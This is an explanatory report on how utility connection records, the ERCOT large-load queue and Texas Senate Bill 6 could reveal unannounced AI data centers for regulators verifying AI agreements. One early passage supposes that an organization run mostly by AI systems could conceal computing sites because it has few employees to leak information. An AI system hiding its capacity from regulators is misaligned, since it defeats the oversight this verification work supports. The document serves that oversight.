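# What electricity connection records reveal about who is building AI data centers

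## What connection records are and what to ask of them

A large AI data center can draw as much power as a big power plant produces, and a company that wants that much electricity from the public grid has to request it well in advance. The request, the engineering studies that follow, the contract, the deposit and, once the site is running, the meter readings all leave records with the local utility, loosely called "connection records." These records are relevant to AI because a firm can build a lot of computing capacity without the public or an AI regulator knowing, and electricity is one of the few inputs that people outside the firm already track for other reasons.

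Nobody has a complete map of AI data centers. The research organization Epoch AI compiles a public map from news, satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that this map covers 46 percent of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide as of December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. The federal government may not have a fuller picture. Tristan Abbey, head of the Energy Information Administration, its energy statistics agency, told Reuters in March 2026 that data centers are a part of the economy "that we don't have a lot of visibility into".

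Connection records tend to give an address without an owner, and chip sales data, which outsiders also follow, tend to do the reverse. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper on enforcing international AI agreements, cites Epoch AI counts that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company but place only 15 percent of the total in a known facility. The 15 percent is a share of chips and rests on older data, so it does not contradict the 46 percent.

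Satellites can also find big sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider them reliable above roughly 10 MW, about what 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw. The main advantage of connection records is that they can reveal projects earlier. A utility may hear of a project before any land is cleared, whereas a satellite image can't show it until afterward.

A regulator can enforce rules based on computing power only against those it can find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) lists power grid analysis among the ways to detect undeclared data centers, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes inspections, supplier documents and open sources. An organization may be harder to find if AI systems make most of its decisions, because whistleblowers and talkative employees are a standard source on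 hidden sites and it might have hardly any employees. It would still need power, and if it drew that power from the grid, some legal person would have to sign for it.

### Loads, meters and megawatts

A load is anything that draws power from the grid, and the term also covers the customer who owns it. A large load is one big enough to need its own grid study; in Texas the threshold is 75 MW for a single site. The utility owns the wires that reach the customer and in most states also sells the power. In much of the country, a separate grid operator runs the transmission system for a whole region, such as ERCOT in most of Texas or PJM in the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest. Elsewhere, the utility usually runs the transmission system itself. The meter sits where the utility's equipment meets the customer's and measures the power that passes between them. If the customer generates power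 on its own side (behind-the-meter generation), the meter registers only the remaining demand, or none.

Megawatts measure how fast a site draws energy. Connection requests use them because the utility has to size its lines and transformers for the highest draw. Megawatt-hours, the unit used on bills, measure the energy used over time. A site that draws a constant 300 MW all year uses 300 × 8,760 = 2,628,000 MWh. If its average draw is 70 percent of its peak (engineers call this ratio the load factor), the total falls to about 1.84 million MWh, and someone who had only that total could not distinguish the site from one that draws a constant 210 MW.

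It is easy to confuse megawatts (MW) of power with megawatt-hours (MWh) of energy. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* equated 189 gigawatts (189,000 MW) of connection requests in Texas with about 40 percent of national electricity consumption in 2025. Developers won't build every requested site and run it at full power all year, but the comparison assumes they will, which would take about 1,656 million MWh.

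### From land option to first power

*Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* (Thomas and Matevosyan, 2026), a report for a nonprofit association of grid specialists, distills current practice for connecting large loads, such as data centers, into seven phases: early talks, application, screening, a study of effects on the grid, a study of the equipment needed, a signed agreement, and construction with testing. Only a minority of places have all seven, and the details vary a lot. Texas has a fairly full version, which its grid operator, ERCOT, explains in *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025).

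**Land and inquiry.** The developer first secures an option to buy or lease land, often through a project company that exists to hold one site and whose name need not identify its owner. The option is a private contract that the landowner knows about, and the county may too if someone files a notice there. The developer then asks the utility informally how much power it could get and when, which gives the utility a rough idea of the project's size and location. The grid operator may hear something at this stage, but the state's utility commission, the federal agencies and the public normally do not.

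**Application and load study.** The formal application is probably the most detailed record in the process. The developer and the utility sign a nondisclosure agreement, and the developer supplies an electrical diagram, technical data and proof that it controls the site, and states how much peak demand it wants and when. In Texas it also submits a Load Commissioning Plan, a schedule for raising the site's demand in steps to the full 300 MW. The utility passes the request to ERCOT, which assigns the project a number. Grid operators elsewhere may learn less, and later. Thomas and Matevosyan describe limited communication between grid operators and customers, with the utility reporting a project when the project needs transmission upgrades.

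Engineers then simulate the grid with the new load to see whether lines overload or voltages become unstable. They have to include other large projects nearby, so ERCOT gives the utility a list of them. Any other affected transmission utilities also take part in the study. The customer may attend the kickoff meeting but must leave during discussion of confidential matters. ERCOT has ten business days to review the preliminary report, which it can extend by twenty, and another ten to review the final one. During this process, the public can see the project only as an unnamed part of a total, if at all.

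**Agreement and deposit.** Once ERCOT approves the studies, the developer has 180 days to sign the necessary agreements, tell the utility to proceed with construction, and provide the money or financial security for it. ERCOT may cancel projects that miss the deadline. Requests cost fairly little before this stage and many are speculative, so the security is the first strong sign in the file that someone means to build. A draft Texas rule would make that sign stronger by returning the remaining security in full only after the customer has run at its contracted peak for five years, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*.

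A state commission often gets involved at this stage too, if the utility needs its approval for a special contract or a new transmission line. The resulting docket may be the first connection record the public can read, though utilities commonly black out the customer's name and the price.

**Construction.** Thomas and Matevosyan estimate that a new data center takes two to three years to develop, much less than a new transmission line. Local authorities learn a good deal during construction, and in many places so does the public, because the builder needs permits. Epoch AI finds that air permits for backup generators often state the number of machines and the address, and sometimes the facility's owner. The utility and the grid operator track the schedule of lines and substations. No federal agency is routinely notified that a load of this size is under construction.

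**Energization.** Before a site first receives power, ERCOT must include it in the computer model that its control room uses and verify that the site's telemetry (automatic measurements sent to the operators) works. From then on, the grid operator can watch this particular data center's power draw in real time. If the site exceeds the limit in its plan, the utility has to tell ERCOT. When a planned transmission upgrade comes into service, the utility needs ERCOT's written approval before it lets demand rise. Federal knowledge is limited even at this stage. Thomas and Matevosyan report that, as of June 2026, large loads did not have to register with NERC, the body that writes reliability standards for the North American grid.

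**Metering.** The utility's meter shows how much of the 300 MW the customer uses each hour. A data center's use tends to stay high and flat day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories show the same pattern, so a utility could not tell from the readings alone that it was serving AI. In practice, the utility also has the customer's application. The public sees only totals. ERCOT reported that 5,302 MW of the large loads it had tracked since 2022 had drawn power by November 18, 2025, about 2 percent of everything in its process, but nobody could locate a site from that figure.

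### Why no national queue of loads exists

An interconnection queue is the list of connection requests that a utility or grid operator is studying. Power plants have something close to a national list, because transmission providers publish their queues of proposed generators and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compiles them each year, as in *Queued Up* (2025). Loads, the customers that draw power, have only separate lists, whose totals can't be added together because they count different things. Frick's *Speed to Power* (2026) reports more than 180 GW of requests in the queue of Oncor, a Texas utility, in May 2026, but its figure for Georgia Power, more than 15 GW in April, counts customers that have committed. Berkeley Lab's July 2026 webinar, also titled *Speed to Power* (2026), still listed how to aggregate and share data on large load connections as an open question.

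The reason is mostly legal. Federal law leaves retail service, meaning sales to the final customer, to the states, and gives interstate transmission and wholesale sales to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). A data center that buys from a utility is a retail customer, however large it is. FERC had never asserted jurisdiction over the connection of retail loads before June 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*.

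On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or change their rules for large loads. It based the orders on its authority over transmission service and, as the law firm White & Case notes, expressly declined to claim new jurisdiction over load connections. States still decide the terms of retail sales, who may sell and where projects are sited, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026). Major grid operators filed their proposals on November 16, and Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, reports that PJM wants to study loads and generators together in a single one-year review. This could make studies faster and more consistent. But a public register of requests is not among the five subjects FERC told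 the operators to address, which include study procedures, cost shifting and co-location with power plants.

Even these orders don't cover large parts of the country. They impose nothing on utilities outside the grid operators' regions, according to Linklaters' *FERC orders data center integration reforms* (2026). FERC's *ERCOT* page states that transmission wholly within ERCOT falls outside the main sections of the Federal Power Act that FERC applies elsewhere, which leaves most of Texas to the state's utility commission. FERC also has little authority over the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority, city-owned utilities and most cooperatives, as GAO, the audit office of Congress, explained in 2003. Someone looking for data centers therefore has to search utility by utility and state by state.

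### Three questions, and who can read the answer

A connection record is useful to someone searching for unannounced computing capacity to the extent that it shows whether and where a site exists, how large it is, and who controls it.

The file on the 300 MW project becomes stronger evidence that the project is real as later records are added. An application shows that someone was interested, a paid deposit makes construction likely, and metered electricity use proves that the site was built. The early records would give a regulator the most warning, but they are the weakest evidence.

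Every application states a size in megawatts, but the power requested can differ from the power first supplied and from the most the site ever uses. A developer may request 300 MW, energize 100 MW in the first year and never draw more than 220 MW. The computers also get less power than the meter records, because cooling and electrical losses take a share. At Scher and Thiergart's figure of about 130 MW for 100,000 H100 chips, a 300 MW connection would supply some 230,000 of them, before any allowance for cooling.

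Control is the hardest thing to establish from connection records. The applicant may be a project company. Its parent may lease the building to a tenant (the company that uses the computers), which may in turn rent them out to an AI developer. Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it or how much of it they use. A utility wants to know whether its customer can pay and whether the grid can carry the load, and neither depends on whose models run in the building.

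All three answers also depend on who is asking. ERCOT holds a separate file on each project, with its connection point, requested demand and schedule. Each month it publishes a chart that sorts the projects into five groups, from those with no study submitted to those that have drawn power. This is aggregate publication, meaning that nobody can pick out one site or company from the published totals. Proposals to police AI through electricity data can give little attention to this gap between what is held and what is published. Koopmanschap and Barten note that power monitoring needs the cooperation of utilities, but their analysis leaves out legal and commercial obstacles, which may be most of the problem in the United States. The utilities, grid operators and commissions that hold the files have no duty to oversee AI. An AI regulator without the legal power to demand those files would see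 only the public monthly chart.

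## Reading an interconnection queue

ERCOT publishes its monthly chart in a slide deck, which is most of what the public can see of the Texas load queue. The March edition of the *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) divides the requested megawatts by project size, customer type, utility, zone, date of request and planned date of first power. It also sorts them into the five stages, from "no studies submitted" to observed power use. If a study finds that the grid can carry only part of a request, the rest goes back under "no studies submitted", so one project can appear in two stages at once.

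The deck contains no project names, addresses or tenants. The zones are too large to search, and ERCOT merges three of them (north, south and Houston) in its chart of loads approved to energize. Where a utility has fewer than five such customers, ERCOT puts them under "other" to protect their data. Sites below 75 MW normally don't enter the queue. At the ratio given earlier, 130 MW for 100,000 H100 chips, a 70 MW site could power about 54,000 chips, not counting the power needed for cooling.

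ERCOT could easily produce a more useful list. *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (Billo, 2026), the April report to ERCOT's board by its vice president for interconnection, includes a sample of the status reports that ERCOT had begun to prepare for utilities. Each row has a request number, a utility, an owner, a size in megawatts and the project's likely treatment in the next study. The entries in the sample are invented, and the real reports go to the utilities. An online portal will eventually replace them, but according to lli-radar, an independent website that follows the Texas queue, it will serve customers and not the public. lli-radar has also compiled the totals from ERCOT's decks since October 2022 into one dataset. A jump in those totals can't show where a project is, but it might corroborate one that a researcher has already found through permits.

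ERCOT publishes much more detail about proposed power plants than about loads. Every month it lists each project in its generator queue, so outsiders can follow a proposed plant until it opens or is abandoned. That queue is about as large as the load queue, with 1,949 active requests totaling 462,785 MW on June 30, 2026. S&P Global's *Texas power market adds almost 1.7 GW of capacity in November* (2025) reported from one month's file that developers had canceled 2.3 GW and that ERCOT had marked another 2.3 GW inactive. ERCOT's March deck on loads mentions only "some project cancellations" and doesn't give a number.

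The generator queue can also reveal a data center. Billo reports a marked rise since late 2025 in proposed generation beside large loads. The queue may list such a plant by name even when its customer's load is reported only as part of a total. Companies sometimes announce these projects themselves. BIC Magazine's *NRG's 1.2 GW Texas generation project advances through ERCOT Batch Zero process* relays a statement from NRG, a power company that had first mentioned the project on an earnings call in August 2026.

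Utilities in other states also tend to publish totals, usually for investors or regulators. Dominion Energy, which serves the data centers of northern Virginia, has shown investors how much data center capacity it has contracted under each type of agreement. Georgia Power regularly reports on its large-load pipeline to the state commission but leaves out most customers' names. Such figures can be better evidence than a grid operator's total because they separate contracts from inquiries, but they don't help much with finding a site.

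### What the Texas totals count

The Texas queue grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to about 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By late March 2026 it had reached 410 GW, and in June ERCOT (2026) reported more than 438 GW. On July 29, ERCOT's chief executive told a Texas Senate committee that it was tracking about 474 GW, with data centers making up about 90 percent, or some 427 GW (Vegas 2026, *ERCOT Update*). The 474 GW total is more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever served.

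Other ERCOT figures from the same months don't match these. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* cites a monthly report for April with 445.8 GW, more than the figure ERCOT gave in June. A chart in Vegas's slides, with data from July 28, adds up to 498 GW. Cancellations, processing delays and different end years could all explain gaps of this size, so a change of 10 or 20 GW between two documents is weak evidence of any change in actual construction.

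Even the large increases partly reflect when requests are filed and recorded. ERCOT's March deck mentions 137 recent submissions that staff had not yet added to the totals, about 140 GW altogether, or just over 1,000 MW each. ERCOT received 198 requests in the first quarter of 2026 as it prepared to change its rules. It had received 225 in all of 2025, with a process built for 40 to 50 a year, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*. Some developers may have hurried to file before the change.

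### How Batch Zero selects projects

ERCOT used to study each large project separately, but every new request could invalidate the studies of projects further along, forcing ERCOT to redo them. Under rules that the state's utility commission approved on June 18, 2026, ERCOT studies all eligible projects of 75 MW or more in groups, starting with Batch Zero, and divides the available transmission capacity among the projects in each group.

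To be eligible, a project generally needed a qualifying grid study by July 10. Unless it was already running or close to running, it also had to submit a dynamic model, a computer model of how its equipment reacts to disturbances on the grid. ERCOT then assigns each project to one of three classes. "Base load" keeps the capacity that earlier studies gave it. "Studied load" may receive all or part of the capacity it requested, or nothing until a later batch. "Excluded load" has to wait for a future study. The averages are calculated from a preliminary count in Vegas's slides.

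| Status on July 28, 2026 | Projects | GW | Average MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 | 433 |
| Eligible, class undecided | 49 | 25 | 510 |
| Eligible as studied load | 127 | 114 | 898 |
| Not eligible, no dynamic model | 47 | 20 | 426 |
| Not eligible, no qualifying study | 315 | 274 | 870 |

The projects with the most secure places in the queue are about half the size of those with no qualifying study. Newer projects may really be larger, but developers can also easily inflate a request they have spent little on.

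ERCOT's preliminary September count included 362 projects requesting 191.8 GW and excluded 373 requesting more than 300 GW, according to *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (Weber, 2026). (Coincidentally, the July count excluded 362 projects.) The September count included 36 more projects than July's, but their combined request was about 13 GW smaller. The excluded projects still averaged over 800 MW, compared with 530 MW for those included.

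These classifications were conditional. ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026), a notice dated September 3, explains that a project could still lose its place if it failed verification or did not fix faults in its dynamic model. Some projects also needed the commission to excuse a requirement they had missed. At the start of December, ERCOT's *Large Load Integration* page still listed verification as a step before final classification, so September's numbers remained provisional.

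An AI regulator would probably be most interested in how Batch Zero verifies projects. ERCOT planned to check a sample of projects while its study ran, but after the governor's pause in August it made the check a condition of classification. Developers had sworn that they met the criteria, and ERCOT can demand supporting documents: purchase orders for equipment with long delivery times, real estate agreements, land use approvals, construction contracts and agreements with end users. A project that relies on an affiliate to qualify must also file a form for that affiliate. Together, these documents could show whether a project is real and who intends to use it. Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update* reports that ERCOT will remove a project if a statement was materially false or if the developer doesn't answer in time.

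The financial test is less demanding. A project that ERCOT moves from base load to studied load must raise its security to $50,000 per MW. For the 300 MW project followed earlier, that is $15 million, which would deter someone with only a land option but is small beside the billions a data center of that size costs. ERCOT will then tell developers how much power they can have in each year from 2028 to 2032, and they face another deadline around June 2027 to post security and prove control of their sites. ERCOT expects to publish the final transmission plan in the fall of 2027. Until developers have committed, even a place in Batch Zero shows only that a project is well prepared.

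A month before the deadline, *ERCOT Large Load* (Haubert, 2026) announced a forecast by the data vendor Enverus that 55 projects totaling 21.7 GW would get through. ERCOT's September figure was almost nine times as high in megawatts. Enverus may not have known about most of the projects, since it worked from a list of 197 while ERCOT was sorting more than 700. It may also have expected stricter screening.

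### Why the queue overstates construction

ABC13 reports that a company needed only to fill out an information form to join the Texas queue, and that speculators did so hoping to profit from the demand for sites. A developer without a tenant can secure land, request 500 MW and offer the place in the queue to cloud companies. If none of them wants it, the request may remain in the totals until somebody cancels it.

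Companies with real plans also add to the excess. A company that wants a single data center may ask several utilities for power and build wherever it is offered the earliest connection date. Energy Central's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* attributes many of the requests to large cloud companies shopping for sites this way. Texas now makes applicants disclose duplicate requests within the state, but a developer may also have applied in Ohio or Georgia, and outsiders cannot remove those duplicates from the published totals.

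A developer may have ordinary reasons to request more power than it will need. It doesn't know how many buildings it will lease, and asking for more later could mean another study, so it makes sense to request enough for the full campus at the outset. A site that plans its own power plant may request less power from the grid than it will use in total.

ERCOT and its regulator don't believe the total either. Thomas Gleeson, the commission's chairman, said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here" (Kern 2026, *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*). The grid also could not serve 427 GW of data centers by the early 2030s at anything like its recent rate of growth. Latitude Media reports that Texas added about 23 GW of generating capacity between 2024 and 2025, and much of the capacity now in the generator queue is solar, which can't run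 a data center at night.

### Discounting a queue

To estimate how much of a queue will be built, an analyst should first merge duplicate requests. Requests of similar size and date from related companies may be for one project, which should count once, at its most advanced stage. The analyst then assigns each remaining project a probability of being built, which depends on its study stage and rises with site control, paid security and visible construction. Finally, the analyst adjusts the amount of power requested, since even a finished site may never draw all of it.

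Suppose a utility has five requests of 300 MW each, 1,500 MW in total. The probabilities below are assumptions chosen to show the method.

| Request | Evidence | Probability | Expected MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Application only | 5% | 15 |
| B | Same developer and dates as A, different county | Merged with A | 0 |
| C | Studies approved, option on land | 30% | 90 |
| D | Studies approved, land bought, security paid | 70% | 210 |
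| E | Under construction | 95% | 285 |
| Total | | | 600 |

The expected total is 600 MW, or 40 percent of the amount requested. ERCOT's April figures, reported by Data Center Frontier, include 5.9 GW of observed load and another 3.2 GW approved but not yet operating. As a rough basis for the size adjustment, these figures suggest that customers had at some point drawn about 65 percent of the power they were approved to use. Applying that ratio would reduce 600 MW to 390 MW, although the ratio is probably too low for sites that are still adding computers.

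Doing all of this requires the individual project files. With ERCOT's public totals, an analyst can discount projects only by stage. In April the queue held 321 GW with no studies submitted, 93.7 GW under review and 22 GW that had met the requirements that follow the studies. If 3 percent of the first group, 15 percent of the second and half of the third get built, along with 90 percent of the 3.2 GW approved, the total including the observed load is about 43 GW. Raising the 3 percent to 10 percent brings the total to about 66 GW. The guess about projects with no studies submitted therefore changes the estimate by more than 20 GW, several times the observed load.

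A discounted total is useful for planning power lines but a poor guide for anyone searching for undeclared sites. Request A adds only 15 MW to the forecast but would be a 300 MW data center if built. An investigator who knew its location could check the site with an occasional satellite image.

### How many requested megawatts have been energized

The observed load in April was 1.3 percent of the queue. lli-radar gives 0.9 percent, using a March figure of 3,883 MW. ERCOT's April number adds up the highest draw each site has ever recorded, whereas the 3,883 MW adds up each site's highest draw in a single month. (ERCOT's deck is from March 2026 but labels that month March 2025, so the figure may also be a year old.)

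Neither percentage is a completion rate, which would be the share of projects due by a certain date that were running by then. Most of the requests are less than two years old and ask for power years from now, so they have had no chance to succeed or fail. Data Center Frontier reports that early in 2026 ERCOT considered a similar measure, a "realization rate" based on whether data centers and similar loads had energized when expected. ERCOT then recommended relying instead on the projects that qualified for Batch Zero. That may suit transmission planning, but it tests whether projects are ready rather than how often past projects energized on schedule.

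A shorter-range forecast allows a partial check. The June edition of Billo's board report, *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (2026), listed about 3.9 GW of large load expected to energize in the fourth quarter of 2026. ERCOT makes this list from its quarterly stability assessment, a late step before a site receives power. If only half of that load arrived, it would still raise April's observed total by a third. But the governor's pause held up data centers in that period, so a shortfall wouldn't necessarily mean that developers had given up.

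### Data centers that never join the queue

A queue can also understate the growth of AI computing, because a company that takes over an existing connection may not need a new one. Cryptocurrency mines are obvious candidates for such takeovers because they already have large substations and approval for hundreds of megawatts. Galaxy, a digital-asset company, owns a former Bitcoin mine in West Texas called Helios. In August 2025 it announced that CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI developers, had committed to lease all 800 MW of the site's approved grid capacity. The lease did not require a new 800 MW entry in the load queue, even though that capacity could supply roughly 600,000 H100 chips if none of the power went to cooling.

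ERCOT's *Large Load Additions at New or Modification of Existing Load Interconnection(s)* (2026), a chapter of its planning guide, applies to modified connections as well as new ones, and ERCOT has a separate form for customers who want to raise their approved demand. But ERCOT has much less reason to restudy a cryptocurrency mine that replaces its machines with AI chips and stays within its approved demand. Data Center Frontier reports that a pending rule would require ERCOT to review material changes to a facility that could affect how it behaves during voltage disturbances, which might well include new computers and power supplies.

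Published categories can hide a cryptocurrency mine's conversion to AI. American Electric Power told investors that data centers made up 88 percent of the 41 GW that its Texas subsidiary had under contract, but it counts cryptocurrency customers as data centers, so that percentage stays the same when a mine switches to AI. ERCOT separates customer types in its deck, but a reader can't tell whether it updates the label when a site's business changes.

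A site's electricity use may show whether a cryptocurrency mine has switched to AI. Many Texas miners shut down for a few hours when power prices spike, while an AI company with expensive chips has more reason to keep running. If a former mine stops responding to high prices, its utility and ERCOT could see the change, but the public could not. Outsiders would do better to look for new cooling equipment and permits for backup generators, since miners can tolerate outages that most AI customers won't accept.

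## What Texas's Senate Bill 6 makes data centers disclose

Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, requires large customers to give their utilities certain information and restricts who else may see it. Some of what ERCOT knows about a project but leaves out of its monthly deck comes from these disclosures. The bill passed the state Senate 31 to 0 and the House 103 to 25, enough for it to take effect immediately. Its sponsors worried about the grid's reliability. The Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) cites an ERCOT estimate that demand would grow by 130 to 150 GW by 2030, on a grid that peaked at 86 GW in 2024.

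The final text, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, doesn't mention data centers or AI. It applies to any customer above a certain size, so a steel mill has the same duties as a data center. None of the duties covers what a building is for, who uses the computers in it or which parent company stands behind the applicant. The act leaves many details to the Public Utility Commission of Texas. Two of the commission's rules matter most here: 16 TAC 25.194 covers new connections, and 16 TAC 25.205 covers large loads that share a site with an existing power plant. (TAC is the Texas Administrative Code.)

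### Which customers the act covers

The connection duties apply to a customer in the ERCOT region who requests a new or expanded connection that would bring a single site's total load above 75 MW. The commission can't raise this threshold, and can lower it only if that is necessary to support business development, limit spending on infrastructure that ends up unused, or keep the grid reliable. It couldn't lower the threshold just to find smaller AI data centers, although it might lower it out of concern for reliability.

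A developer could avoid the duties by building two 70 MW sites some distance apart. The act doesn't define "single site", so someone has to decide when two neighboring buildings count as one site.

Expansions raise a similar problem. *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (Boldt, 2026), a law firm's summary of the March 2026 draft of rule 25.194, lists three cases that the draft covered: a new connection of at least 75 MW, an expansion that reaches 75 MW for the first time, and an addition of at least 75 MW to a connection already that large. By that description, a 100 MW site could have added 70 MW without triggering the rule. The act seems to cover such an expansion, because the site's total load would be well over the threshold.

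A company that takes over an existing connection without enlarging it, as CoreWeave did at Helios, does not have to disclose anything because it makes no request. The act does apply when a project changes owners before it is built, because it counts a "successor in interest" as the customer. A cloud company that buys a speculator's pending request therefore takes on the speculator's duties.

### Similar requests elsewhere in Texas

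A customer requesting an electricity connection must tell its utility whether it is pursuing a "substantially similar" request elsewhere in Texas whose approval would lead it to materially change, delay or withdraw the original request. The customer may withhold or anonymize competitively sensitive details.

Suppose a developer wants to build one 300 MW campus and has requested power from two utilities in different counties. Each utility should learn that a second request exists, but it may not learn where. Knowing only that the other request exists would help a utility judge how likely the customer is to build, but wouldn't let it identify the duplicate and remove it from a forecast. ERCOT has a better chance of doing both because the two utilities send it their applications.

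The duty also depends on the developer's own account of its plans. A developer that intends to build both campuses has nothing to disclose, because approval of one request wouldn't affect the other. Outsiders would have trouble proving that it never intended to build the second one. A developer with a separate project company for each site might also argue that neither company has a second request, since the act puts the duty on "the customer" and doesn't say whether a sister company's request counts.

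### Backup generation

Once connected, a customer must give the utility information about its on-site backup generators, and the utility must pass that information to ERCOT. This applies only to generators that cannot export power to the grid and that together can serve at least half of the site's demand. For a 300 MW campus, the threshold is 150 MW, or fifty diesel generators of 3 MW each.

ERCOT needs the information for emergencies. After it has used almost all the services it buys on the market, it may direct the utility to make the customer switch to its own generators or cut its demand. The act doesn't specify which details the customer must provide, such as fuel, the number of generators or how long they can run. This provision also doesn't contain the permission to withhold or anonymize that applies to similar requests.

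ERCOT could compare the disclosures with air permits, which often list the same generators. An investigator might also use them to guess what a site does, since a cryptocurrency mine rarely needs enough backup power to keep half its machines running. But the disclosures come after the site has a connection, so an investigator couldn't use them to spot a new project early.

ERCOT may learn more about a site's business through another part of the act, which requires it to create a service that pays customers of at least 75 MW to reduce demand before an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice. Customers that already cut demand in response to wholesale prices can't take part, and ERCOT determines which customers do that, so it will have to examine how applicants respond to high prices. This is one of the better ways to distinguish a mine from an AI data center. The provision gives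 ERCOT no reason to examine sites that don't apply.

### Land, fees and security

The customer must show that it controls the site through ownership, a lease or another legal interest that the commission accepts. The utility thereby learns the exact location and the name of whoever holds the land, although that may be only the project company.

The customer also pays the utility a flat fee of at least $100,000 for the first screening study. On a 300 MW request this comes to about $333 per MW, too little to deter many speculators. If the customer asks for more capacity after the study, it has to pay another fee based on the new request, so the utility's file can show how the plan grew. Any unused part of the first fee counts toward the customer's later obligations at the same site.

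Finally, the customer must make a financial commitment toward the transmission equipment it needs. It can provide security at a set amount per megawatt, contribute directly to construction costs, or provide security under an agreement to pay for major equipment or services before it signs a contract for electric service. The commission may accept other forms. An agreement to pay for transformers is probably better evidence of construction than a deposit, because the customer must have decided roughly what to build and when.

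The act doesn't let customers withhold from the utility, or anonymize, details of their land rights or payments. City-owned utilities and electric cooperatives may also add their own requirements, and the commission can't limit that authority. A city could presumably make service conditional on being told which AI company would occupy a campus.

### Who may see the information

The act puts its tightest restrictions on what customers disclose about similar requests. A utility may not sell, share or disclose this information except to the commission or ERCOT, with appropriate confidentiality protections. Two utilities that suspect they have the same customer therefore can't compare these disclosures.

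To check compliance with transmission planning standards, ERCOT can obtain any information that the utility has collected. Customer-specific or competitively sensitive information obtained this way is confidential and exempt from the Texas Public Information Act, the law that lets anyone request government records. Under that law, an agency that wants to withhold a record normally has to ask the state attorney general for a ruling, and the requester can argue that no exception applies. Because Senate Bill 6 explicitly exempts this information, a requester has much less basis for that argument.

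The act protects information that is customer-specific *or* competitively sensitive, so meeting either condition is enough. The connection file for a campus that has run for three years under a publicly known owner may have little commercial value left, but it remains confidential because it is about a specific customer. The act sets no end date for this protection. ERCOT can still publish totals.

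The only thing the act requires the commission to publish is its decision on each proposal to put a large load beside an existing power plant. The commission must post the decision on its website, but it may not include anything competitively sensitive or otherwise confidential. The act doesn't define "competitively sensitive" for this purpose. A developer might want the phrase to cover the tenant's name, the price of power and perhaps the size of the load, which would leave readers with little beyond the outcome.

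### The case for secrecy and the case for publication

Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to keep a request private. A landowner who knows that a 300 MW campus depends on one more parcel can charge far more for it. A competitor can learn from a series of requests how much computing capacity a company expects to have in three years, and may try to get power in the same area first. Confidentiality may also make the files more useful to ERCOT, because developers that expected their answers to become public would probably disclose as little as the rules allowed.

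Companies also want secrecy to protect their negotiations with governments. The National Law Review's *The “But For” Dilemma* (2026) explains that a company seeking a tax abatement or state grant typically has to show that its project would not be viable without the money. Draft rule 25.194 required companies to control land and make financial commitments early, which could make that claim harder to believe. A county deciding whether to give up tax revenue therefore has an equally good reason to want the file.

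Other electricity customers have an interest in publication because they may have to pay for power lines built for projects that fail. Public files would also let researchers find duplicate requests and check developers' claims. ERCOT already lists proposed power plants individually, though their developers also worry about land prices and competitors. The generator queue is still long, so naming projects doesn't seem to have driven them away. The comparison is imperfect because a data center's size reveals more about its owner's plans than a solar farm's does.

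The commercial arguments for confidentiality are strongest before a developer has bought its land and secured its power. Once the site is running, competitors can photograph the buildings, and the developer has already paid the landowner. Publishing each connected site's location and approved demand would harm companies much less than publishing their applications, and would still help anyone mapping computing capacity. But the exemption for customer-specific information protects old files as fully as new ones, so the legislature would probably have to change the act first.

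### How the connection rule changed before adoption

The commission voted to publish a draft of rule 25.194 on March 12, 2026, and took comments until April 17. *Now What?*, the law firm Lloyd Gosselink's guide to the new Texas utility laws, projected a final rule by July. The commission adopted it on September 18, while the governor's pause on new data center connections was in effect.

The commission softened its draft rule before adopting it, dropping a nonrefundable connection fee and giving projects more time to meet their deadlines for taking power (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). The fee would have been $50,000 per MW, or $15 million for a 300 MW campus. The draft would also have required the developer to post security at the same rate, another $15 million, before ERCOT began its study.

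Utilities also disliked parts of the draft. Boldt explains that they would have had to subtract fees and forfeited security from their rate base, the investment on which regulators let them earn a return. A customer's failure could therefore have reduced the utility's earnings.

Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026), from a small news site, reports that the final terms set a flat study fee of $100,000, the minimum in the act, and let a customer fall up to 24 months behind its schedule before the utility must report the unused capacity to ERCOT. The utility then deducts what the customer owes from the customer's security and returns the rest. The draft allowed only six months, and Mondaq reports that a customer who missed that deadline would have forfeited 80 percent of what remained after costs.

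If a developer posted $15 million in security and then abandoned its project with $3 million in costs unpaid, the draft rule would have returned $2.4 million of the remaining $12 million. The final rule would return all $12 million, assuming the same amount of security. Connecting is still expensive, and the National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026) advises developers to prepare for nonrefundable payments toward construction, considerable security and, eventually, contracts with long-term minimum bills.

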